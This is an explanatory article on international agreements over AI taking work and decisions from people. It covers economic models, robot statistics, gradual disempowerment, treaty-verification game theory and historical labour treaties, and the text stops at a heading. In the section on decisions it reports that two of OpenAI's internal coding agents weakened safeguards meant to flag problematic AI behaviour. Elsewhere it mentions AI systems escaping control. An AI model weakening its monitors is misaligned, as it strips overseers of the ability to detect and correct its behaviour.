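# International agreements on the transfer of work and decisions from people to AI

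## The transfer of work and decisions from people to AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots are taking over work and some decisions from people. This transfer ("the transition") has three parts, which move at different speeds. Software takes over mental work, such as writing code or reviewing contracts. Robots take over physical work, so far mostly in factories. In firms, armies and governments, AI systems make decisions that managers, officers and officials used to make.

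AI labour is work that AI systems, or robots under their control, do in place of people. Compute means the chips and processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Present systems have not reached that level, but several developers are aiming for it, including OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital (machines, software, buildings and companies).

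### Mental work

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as finding a fault in software, repairing it and testing the repair. Agents can shift income from workers to the owners of AI. Suppose a company pays lawyers $60 an hour to review contracts, and each lawyer reviews two an hour. Each review costs $30, all of it wages. If an agent does the review for $7.50, the company switches, and the $7.50 goes to the owners of the AI model and of the data centre where it runs.

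The other $22.50 still goes to someone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the institute of the AI developer Anthropic, models an economy in which each task goes to labour or to capital, whichever does it more cheaply. A task's share of total spending varies with its relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ measures how easily buyers substitute one task for another and is set at 0.5. If the cost of a review falls to a quarter, its share of spending therefore falls by half, since the square root of a quarter is a half. Of every $100 that once went to lawyers for reviews, about $50 would go to owners of capital and $50 to other tasks, many of which people still do.

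In the model, workers benefit in the long run because companies can always build more machines, competition brings the return on capital back to its usual level, and the gains end up in wages. Until then, capital is slow to expand and its owners collect part of the gain. Korinek and colleagues run the model to 2030 under three sets of assumptions and attach no probabilities to them. With modest change, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% below the path they would have followed without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34% above it. The 34% figure depends on the model leaving out rapid progress in robotics, which means that builders and electricians face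 no competition from machines.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how agents speed up the company's own researchers. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise could come from researchers choosing better tasks to give the agents. The company also maintains that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade, however, the researchers'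 median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

Outside the AI companies, the evidence is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers change careers, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported when the nonprofit launched. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them.

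The researchers warn that AI may not account for the whole gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom came in the same years, and the size of any shortfall depends on the trend used for comparison, which here is growth from 2005 to 2019. Evidence about who is losing out implicates AI somewhat more directly. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by subject and finds that those with the most AI-exposed degrees saw initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Korinek and colleagues nonetheless find the effects on the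 labour market as a whole "relatively muted" so far, which is consistent with either a small change or the early years of a large one.

### Physical work

Machines that replace physical work, even simple ones, shift income in much the same way. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. The money that paid three of the four wages now goes to the kiosk maker and the shop's owners, or to customers if prices fall. Cheaper checkout does not lead people to buy many more groceries, so the shop has little reason to hire the three cashiers back for other work.

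The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of factory robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), the number of factory robots in use worldwide grew by 9% in 2025 to 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59% of them in China.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
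|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that China had 2,027,000 factory robots in 2024. That is about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second-largest stock, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Many of these machines are arms that repeat a programmed motion. AI lets robots handle work that varies from one minute to the next, which is most of the physical work that people still do.

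Companies are building humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, to do that work. Shipments are small but growing very fast, and estimates of them differ widely. The market researcher IDC put world shipments in the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) also cites IDC, but puts China's share at 77.9% rather than 95%. That is just over 19,000 robots, which would leave fewer than 6,000 for all other countries. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that other firms' world totals for the same six months start at 19,100, while one Chinese industry alliance estimates that Chinese makers alone shipped more than 30,000. A second Chinese industry body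 puts China's shipments above 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. Because these estimates differ by a factor of two, they would be a poor basis for any agreement that limits the number of robots.

### Decisions

Nobody counts the decisions transferred to AI the way the IFR counts robots, and formal records can mislead because a person's name often stays on a document after that person has stopped making the decision. For example, an AI system might draft every ruling in a benefits office for an official to sign. With 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, the official would have less than two and a half minutes for each, while reading a file properly might take half an hour. The official could refuse any draft, and the ruling would legally be the official's own, but in practice the outcome would depend on the system and therefore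 on the people who chose it and wrote its instructions. Those people may work for a supplier that no claimant has heard of.

Pressure to cut costs also encourages offices to defer to AI. Tawil notes that even where a system is right 99% of the time, people often still have to check all of its output, which can take nearly as long as doing the work themselves. An office that wants substantial savings therefore has to check less. An official who wrongly overrules the system will also have more to explain than one who went along with it.

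Something similar happens in firms and armies. When software ranks 1,000 applications and a manager reads only the top 20, the software has ruled out the other 980. An officer who approves targets from a list compiled by software can remove one but cannot easily see what the list leaves out. Sometimes no person approves the action. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In such cases people can gradually lose authority while the procedure stays the same, without a handover, which is a deliberate decision to give AI systems final authority over some matter. This is one route to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence without any sudden takeover.

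### Three expert views on jobs

Experts who look at the same labour-market figures expect very different futures. Tawil sorts them into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

The alarmed camp expects AI to replace much white-collar labour within roughly a decade. Its members reason that AI systems will soon be able to do most of the tasks in most office jobs, that employers will adopt them quickly because they are cheap and work around the clock, and that new jobs will not make up for the loss. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The camp can cite GDPval, an OpenAI test of real professional tasks that average seven hours. On 220 of the tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83% of the time.

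Others expect the same process to take several decades. They argue that AI systems still fail at long and complex work, make errors that are hard to catch, and require firms to reorganise before they see the benefits. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. Their strongest evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a test built on freelance projects that take a person several days. In March 2026 the best system completed 4.17% of them to a human standard. That result is already dated, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. The argument about reorganisation has held up better, because researchers at an AI company are among the fastest adopters of AI, and a hospital or an insurer will adopt it more slowly.

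People who are excited about AI believe it will create more work than it destroys. They expect cheaper services to attract more customers, people to spend what they save on other things, and new kinds of business to appear. One study that Tawil cites found that Finnish firms that bought advanced machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used the machinery to make new products. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets alone to produce this growth in work, while the economist David Autor thinks it is possible only if AI is "used well". Farming is a difficult precedent for both views, because its productivity grew faster than demand for food and employment collapsed.

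The camps disagree mainly about how fast AI improves and spreads, and about whether new jobs arrive quickly enough. Tawil adds that each camp could be right in turn, with slow adoption at first and an abrupt change after a technical breakthrough. He recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and retraining, steps a single government can take alone.

### Forms of international agreement

Governments can choose among several forms of agreement. The strongest is the treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law. Once negotiators settle the text, a state signs it to signal its intent to join, and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. In most cases the state is bound only when it later ratifies the treaty, which is a domestic act. In the United States the president ratifies after two thirds of the Senate consent; in China the Standing Committee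 of the National People's Congress decides. A treaty enters into force once it has the ratifications its text requires. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China signed it that year but have not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

States can also leave many treaties after a period of notice, which is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea invoked that treaty's withdrawal clause in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

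A political declaration creates no legal duty, so it does not need ratification. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause serious harm and promised to cooperate on the problem. An understanding between two leaders, the form most at issue in the US–China summits of 2026, is looser still and can be reached very quickly. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. No treaty covered these pledges, and neither side had a way to inspect what the other did. A few willing states can also make a pact among themselves, binding or not, and let others join later. Five countries signed the Schengen Agreement on open borders in 1985,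 and most of Europe has since joined.

Speed matters more in agreements on AI than it did in agreements on border posts. The engineer Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, calls for a global agreement on AI limits. He expects any standard that governments set today to need revision within a year or two, which is often less time than ratification alone takes.

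As of December 2026, no agreement in any of these forms covers the whole transfer of work and decisions from people to AI. Labour treaties protect people in certain kinds of work, a minimum tax applies to some profits of multinational companies, and a few commitments concern human control over weapons. States negotiated each of these separately, for its own purpose, and none sets a general rule for AI labour or the income it produces.

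## Why countries might need an agreement, and the case against one

Any government can regulate AI labour within its own borders. It can tax AI labour, limit how fast employers replace their staff, or require that a person decide every benefit claim. The argument for an international agreement is that a country adopting such rules alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and some of what it gives up goes to its rivals. If one country requires a human underwriter to approve every insurance policy, its insurers keep paying wages that foreign insurers have stopped paying, and customers who can buy abroad have a reason to do so. A heavy tax on data centres encourages their owners to build the next one elsewhere. An army that waits for an officer to approve each strike will react more slowly than one that does not.

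Every other government faces the same choice, so each may move faster than it would like. All of them could then go through a transition that none would have chosen, even if they could foresee the result. If a fast transition were good for everyone, the race would only spread a useful technology sooner. The case for an agreement therefore also depends on showing how a fast transition would do harm.

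### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to run. Firms need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

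Wages give people much of their say over what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most consumers can spend because they work. If AI takes over that work, the wages no longer go to them. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but command a shrinking share of an economy that increasingly serves AI operations. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have had natural limits, because a community ruined by one could no longer spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even after it had ruined the people who held it.

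The part about states bears most directly on treaties. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes gain from keeping those citizens healthy, educated and willing to comply. If a state collects 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending, it loses about 8% of its revenue when a tenth of its people stop working. If AI companies pay 90% and people only 10%, it loses about 1%. A government in that position can still choose to serve its citizens, but it loses much less by neglecting them.

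Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do, because they can refuse orders and the government cannot safely abuse the population they come from. AI-controlled weapons and surveillance would weaken that limit, and could let a state break up protests before they grow. If AI systems also draft and interpret the law, citizens may need another AI system to understand it.

Kulveit and colleagues support this with history. They attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Their examples include South Korea and Taiwan, where autocracies invested in education and gave way to democracy about two generations later. Governments that live on oil income, which political scientists call rentier states, can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway became a major oil exporter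 and stayed a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. Other rich democracies might cope with AI revenue just as well, although Norway never stopped needing its workers.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho also argues that once elites no longer need a healthy and educated workforce, they have little reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

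A single country could try to limit the transfer of work and decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They doubt that one country could maintain such rules for long. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind states that hand more of it to AI. If only some countries restrain themselves, those whose people have lost the most influence could end up with the strongest economies. Companies also have more reason to evade rules that sacrifice more value. Kulveit and colleagues write that the success of these measures "will depend on international coordination", and even then they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

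Kulveit and colleagues offer no draft treaty, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the transfer of work and decisions to AI. A state that shares out AI income gains leverage over the people who depend on the payments, so an agreement that only moved money could leave citizens richer but less powerful. Governments would also need better statistics to tell whether an agreement was working. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to record the AI share of national output separately from labour and capital, and to estimate how many large corporate decisions AI systems make.

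### A two-country example

A simple game between two countries, A and B, gives an idea of how much checking an agreement would need. Each country either makes the transition slowly or races. The numbers are invented and stand for how well each country does overall.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

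If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 1, so A does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. A promise to go slowly doesn't change this by itself, because each country still gains by breaking it.

Inspection can change the sum. Suppose the countries agree to go slowly and inspectors catch a cheat with probability p. If they do, both countries race and get 2. If they miss it, the cheat gets 4. On average, cheating is worth

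2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3. It pays when 4 − 2p ≤ 3, so p must be at least 1/2.

Now suppose a lone racer gains a decisive advantage worth 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 8p, so p must be at least 7/8. If the advantage were worth 100, p would have to be about 99%. Perhaps no single method of inspection is that reliable, but combining methods can help. Two independent checks that each catch 65% of cheating together catch almost 88%, which is just over 7/8. Real checks are rarely independent, since a government that hides a data centre from satellites will probably disguise its electricity use as well.

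The example also assumes that inspectors catch cheating early enough to restore an even race. If the cheating country keeps part of its lead and ends up with 3 rather than 2, cheating is worth 4 − p, and a country gains by cheating unless detection is certain.

Even with good inspection, whether A should keep an agreement depends on how far it trusts B to do the same. With p at 3/4, if B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it and 2.5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 1.75 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A should keep the agreement only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will. Several European governments handled this problem by ratifying the 1919 convention on the eight-hour day on condition that their competitors did the same.

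### When racing harms the racer

The case for a treaty weakens if racing hurts the country that does it, for instance because it deploys AI systems that it cannot control. Call this damage c. A lone racer then gets 4 − c, and two racers get 2 − c each. A country that goes slowly still gets 3 if the other also goes slowly and 1 if the other races. If c is more than 1, going slowly is better whatever the other country does. With c at 1.5, for example, racing brings 2.5 instead of 3 against a slow country, and 0.5 instead of 1 against a racer. The countries then don't need a treaty or inspectors. They only need to know how large c is, so published research on what goes wrong might do more good than negotiation.

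This holds only if the people who decide also bear the damage. A government that counts only half of c sees a loss of 0.75, expects 3.25 from racing alone, and races. Gradual disempowerment fits this case fairly well, because a government can gain power over its citizens while they lose influence over it. An AI system that escapes control threatens ministers too, so they have their own reason to be careful.

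Damage can also cross borders. An AI system that escapes control in country A could disable country B's power grid, so B needs A to show restraint even if B would never join the race.

### When an early lead lasts

How long a lone racer's lead lasts determines whether its prize is closer to 4 or 10. In earlier technologies, rivals have usually caught up with the leaders by copying and investing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower to examine whether the same would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task a person can do.

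The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in chips and data centres. The quality gap, Δx, evolves as follows:

rate of change of Δx = φ + λΔx + βΔz.

Here φ is the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. Δz is the gap in AI use, and β measures how much a country's AI improves because the country uses it more. If λ is negative, the quality gap tends to shrink by itself as the follower catches up. If λ is positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, which widens the gap further.

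A gap can widen even when λ is negative, because wider use improves AI and better AI encourages wider use. When chips are plentiful, the leader pulls away if the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both strengths are 0.9 and both rates are 0.2. Either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, but together the gaps grow because 0.81 exceeds 0.04. A leader can also spend its extra income on chips that the follower cannot afford to match.

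Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and most other values picked at random from wide ranges. The countries converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap kept widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average about 30% richer. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap.

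These percentages describe Sytsma's ranges of assumptions, not probabilities of real events. To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year, and no large economy has sustained even half that rate. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably. It leaves out loss of control and the resulting damage that would make racing unattractive. Still, it seems safe to conclude that leads are much more likely to last if AI speeds up its own development. Governments cannot dismiss that possibility, because OpenAI's agents already carry out part of the company's research.

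Sytsma also tests what the follower can do once the leader's income is five times its own. The most effective option is to restrict the leader's access to chips and to the supply chains it needs to expand. Strong restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the relevant runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. An agreement would face the same problem if a party broke it by running a covert AI project. Inspectors who found the project after several years might be too late to restore an even race, and in that case even a detection rate of 7/8 would not deter cheating.

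### Whether national policy is enough

Even if all of this is true, a treaty may not be the right tool, because a single government can provide much of what displaced workers need. In September 2026, the AI developer Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to debate the consequences of AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the institute, evaluates eleven economic policies by how they would affect people's welfare and democratic power, how well they would hold up in different futures, and how feasible they are. It starts from the view that society already has the means to shape the economic change.

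A Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, rates 24 measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. It recommends a phased strategy built on a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a threshold. If the threshold were $30,000 and the state paid half of any shortfall, someone with no earnings would receive $15,000 and someone earning $20,000 would receive $5,000. The ratings come from an automated method, which is a poor way to predict what a parliament would pass, and Google DeepMind has an interest in remedies that don't restrict AI development.

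Other researchers also look mainly to national governments. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine the US federal debt under several AI scenarios and see particular value in policies that would work across them. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts measures for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". A country can take any of these measures without foreign approval, which is a strong point in favour of retraining or income support. But if one country uses brakes to slow AI adoption, its competitors can take advantage.

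The other weakness is funding. Trammell and Ho, who compare proposals for universal payments, explicitly set aside how the state would raise the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that the usual tax base shrinks as labour's share of income falls. They favour taxes on rents, which are profits beyond what an investor needs in order to go ahead. For example, a company might expect a 20% return on a data centre that it would build for 8%. The state could tax the extra 12 points without stopping the project, as long as the return didn't fall below 8%. But if a neighbouring country taxes the extra profit at half the rate, the company may build there. So a country can provide income support on its own, but it may need other countries' cooperation to collect the tax that pays for it.

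National promises may also be fragile. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that people usually have to extract social contracts from the powerful and rarely receive them from above. Workers can strike for one while employers need them, but those whom AI has replaced have less to bargain with, and a future government could cut their payments with little risk to itself. An international agreement could make such cuts harder, but only up to a point, because governments also negotiate treaties from above and can withdraw from them.

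### Growth and cures

Slower adoption of AI could slow economic growth and delay new medical treatments. If a drug would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by three years would mean 300,000 more deaths. That is a heavy loss in return for protection against a danger that may not arise. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI will often mean giving up benefits.

One argument for delay is that it is temporary, while a loss of human influence might be permanent. If AI brought equal benefits in each of the next 100 years, a three-year delay would give up about 3% of them. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing all the benefits by more than about three percentage points. This calculation leaves out the people who would die during the delay and miss the later benefits, and nobody knows how much an agreement would lower the risk.

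A narrow agreement is easier to defend. Governments could restrict the use of AI to command weapons or decide court cases, for example, and leave medical research alone. Limiting computing power in general would restrict medical research too, because the same chips can be used to design drugs and to replace clerks.

### Incumbents and authoritarian states

Agreements tend to favour whoever is ahead when they are signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, the ones that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967. A deal to ration computing power, such as the proposal known as Plan A, would need a starting division, and the current one may be the easiest to agree on. Rules that are expensive to follow also favour companies that already have large legal departments.

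Yet rivalry without rules also concentrates power. In Carvalho's scenario, governments are so desperate to win that they exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation. The companies then buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and much of the world economy ends up in a few hands in the United States and China. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which an agreement on AI could leave intact. Negotiators could also reserve some computing power for newcomers, although incumbents involved in the talks would have a strong reason to keep that share small.

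The worry about authoritarian governments is harder to answer. A state that has to account for every advanced chip learns a great deal about who is using them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that giving states more power to contain the effects of AI can weaken citizens' control over the state. Inspectors would also probably catch more cheating in open societies, where journalists, courts and whistleblowers make a large project difficult to hide. In the two-country example, suppose inspectors would catch 80% of cheating in A, which is open, but only 40% in B, which is closed. With the prize at 4, cheating would get A 2.4 and B 3.2, so A would keep the agreement and B would break it.

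Inspectors could narrow the difference by focusing on things that are hard to hide anywhere, such as chip factories and power stations. It is also unclear whether open societies would do better in a race. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if a government can control them, do not build rival power bases or challenge orders out of conviction, so they especially appeal to governments that put control first. If such a government moved fast, democracies that had to keep up might end up with similar surveillance and automated armies.

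### If superintelligence is not near

An agreement would also be premature if AI turned out to be "a normal technology", one that raises productivity while workers gradually move to other jobs. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) uses that phrase to describe one side of the debate. Economic data give this view some support. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, finds the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what agents can do. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) attributes much of this to coordination. A company depends on many people working together, so agents that are good at individual tasks may change little until they also work well with one another.

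That explanation does not guarantee a slow transition, because agents could become better at coordination quite suddenly. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They also listed weaknesses, such as an AI system's failure to run a small vending-machine business reliably, but their evidence ends in November 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the trends of the past decade held for only a year or two longer, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He heads Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in that expectation. He also warned that AI moves faster than Congress. That warning does not depend on his commercial interest, and it applies to treaties too.

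Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment does not require superintelligence, because a long series of small improvements would be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, employers would have less reason to replace people, and institutions would have time to adapt. Even then, today's AI systems could take over many decisions, because offices and armies have yet to make full use of them.

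Governments could negotiate an agreement before they settle this dispute, and have its duties begin only when a chosen measurement passes a threshold. The choice of measurement would matter. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, so an agreement that took effect only when unemployment rose could come too late.

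## Labour treaties, from the match industry to platform work

Long before AI, governments worried that a country that protected its workers would lose trade to one that did not. Labour treaties are the oldest agreements made in response to that fear. An early treaty on poisonous matches largely succeeded, but one on the eight-hour day failed to bind most of the leading industrial powers. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first labour treaty that deals with management by software.

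### Poisonous matches

In the nineteenth century many match manufacturers used white phosphorus, which was cheap and lit easily. Its fumes gave some of their workers a disease called phossy jaw. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926), a report for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes swollen and ulcerated gums, teeth that fell out, and a jawbone that slowly died, sometimes with open channels through the cheek. Some patients died of infection.

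European governments first tried to make the work safer. They limited the phosphorus in a match to 10%, and ordered ventilation, dental inspections, shorter hours and regular changes of job, but workers still fell ill. By the end of the century manufacturers could instead use phosphorus sesquisulphide, which made a good match and did not cause the disease.

In September 1906 Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a convention in Bern. Its main rule, as printed in the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), requires each party to ban the manufacture, import and sale of matches that contain white phosphorus. The parties also promised to send one another their laws on the subject and reports on how they applied them. No party could leave in the first five years, and leaving after that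 required a year's notice. The convention created no inspectors and no penalties.

The import ban made up for much of that. A German manufacturer who switched to the safer compound did not have to compete in German shops with poisonous matches from abroad, and a foreign manufacturer who refused to switch could no longer sell in seven countries. Governments did not need to visit foreign factories, because a chemist could test imported matches.

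The ban offered no such protection in countries outside the convention, which may be why some large exporters were slow to join. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, Sweden joined in 1920, Japan in 1921 and China in 1923. Britain sent delegates to Bern but told them not to sign, as the home secretary confirmed to parliament (Hansard, 1906). It joined two years later, for the United Kingdom but not its colonies.

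### The American match tax

The United States never joined, but it got rid of the matches anyway. Moss (1994), in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, finds that almost all interested parties supported a ban. No state wanted to go first, because its match factories might move to a neighbour, and the federal government had no power to regulate business inside a state. The states were stuck like countries A and B in the two-country example, except that a national government could impose a tax in all of them at once.

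Reformers and business leaders persuaded Congress to use that power. The US Congress' *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set a tax of two cents per hundred matches, high enough to make them unsellable. Manufacturers had to register, put a tax stamp on every packet and open their books to inspectors. A manufacturer who cheated on the tax could lose the factory. The act also banned imports of white phosphorus matches from January 1913 and exports from January 1914. All imported matches needed a certificate from the government of the country where they were made, confirming that they contained no white phosphorus.

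The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the safe compound, so the tax could have given it the whole market, but according to Ward, the company let its competitors use the patent. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the tax and the substitute together with ending the disease in the industry. The American case also makes it hard to say how much the Bern convention achieved by itself, since a large country reached the same result without it.

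Both the convention and the tax covered only matches, which left other workers exposed to white phosphorus. By the 1920s Ward was recording new cases of phossy jaw among people who made fireworks or prepared the phosphorus itself. Only three of the 57 American fireworks manufacturers used white phosphorus, but no rule prohibited it.

### The eight-hour day

Delegates to the ILO's first conference, held in Washington in 1919, urged all members to join the Bern convention, and 13 countries had done so by early 1924, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924). The delegates also adopted a much broader convention, the Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, which limited work in factories, mines, construction and transport to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. It exempted managers, let employers average shift workers' hours over three weeks, and required overtime pay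 of at least one and a quarter times the normal rate. Japan could keep a 57-hour week in most industries, and India a 60-hour week.

The United States, Britain, Germany and Japan never ratified the ILO's 1919 convention on working hours. The United States did not join the ILO until 1934. British employers and unions had negotiated their own agreements on hours, and some of these, notably on the railways, allowed overtime and Sunday work that the convention did not. Germany introduced the eight-hour day in 1918 but loosened the rule in 1923. In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Belgium met in London to agree on what the convention meant, but Britain and Germany still did not ratify it.

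Austria, Italy, Latvia and France ratified conditionally, each declaring that its ratification would take effect only once certain competitors had ratified too. France waited for Britain and Germany to ratify, so its ratification of 1927 never took effect.

A condition of this kind protects a country from being the only one to keep an agreement, but it gives competitors no new reason to join. Each country added to the list also makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a government will be bound only if five rivals ratify, and each independently has an 80% chance of ratifying. The chance that all five ratify is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the government requires any four of the five, the chance rises to about 74%. Both figures are probably too high, because one refusal makes the next more likely, but a threshold would still be easier to meet than a fixed list.

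### Why the match convention did better

Shortening working hours cost employers more than making matches safer. A factory that moves from a 54-hour week to 48 hours and pays the same weekly wage spends 12.5% more on each hour of work. If wages make up half of its costs and people work no faster, its goods become about 6% more expensive. The cost recurs every year, and in 1919 it affected nearly every industry at once, whereas there were few match manufacturers and they had a substitute for white phosphorus.

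Cheating was also easier to detect in the match industry. Customs officers could enforce the rule on matches at the border by checking what the matches were made of. They could not tell from a roll of cloth how long the weaver had worked, so a country that wanted to enforce the 48-hour week abroad would have needed inspectors in foreign mills.

The hours convention was of some use. About fifty countries eventually ratified it, and several that stayed out had the eight-hour day in their own law, often because unions had won it. But it failed in its purpose as a treaty, which was to free governments from worrying about their main competitors. A general limit on AI labour would have the same weaknesses. It would be expensive, cover almost every industry, and leave no trace in the product, since an insurance policy, for example, looks the same whether a person or a program approved it.

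### The vote on platform work

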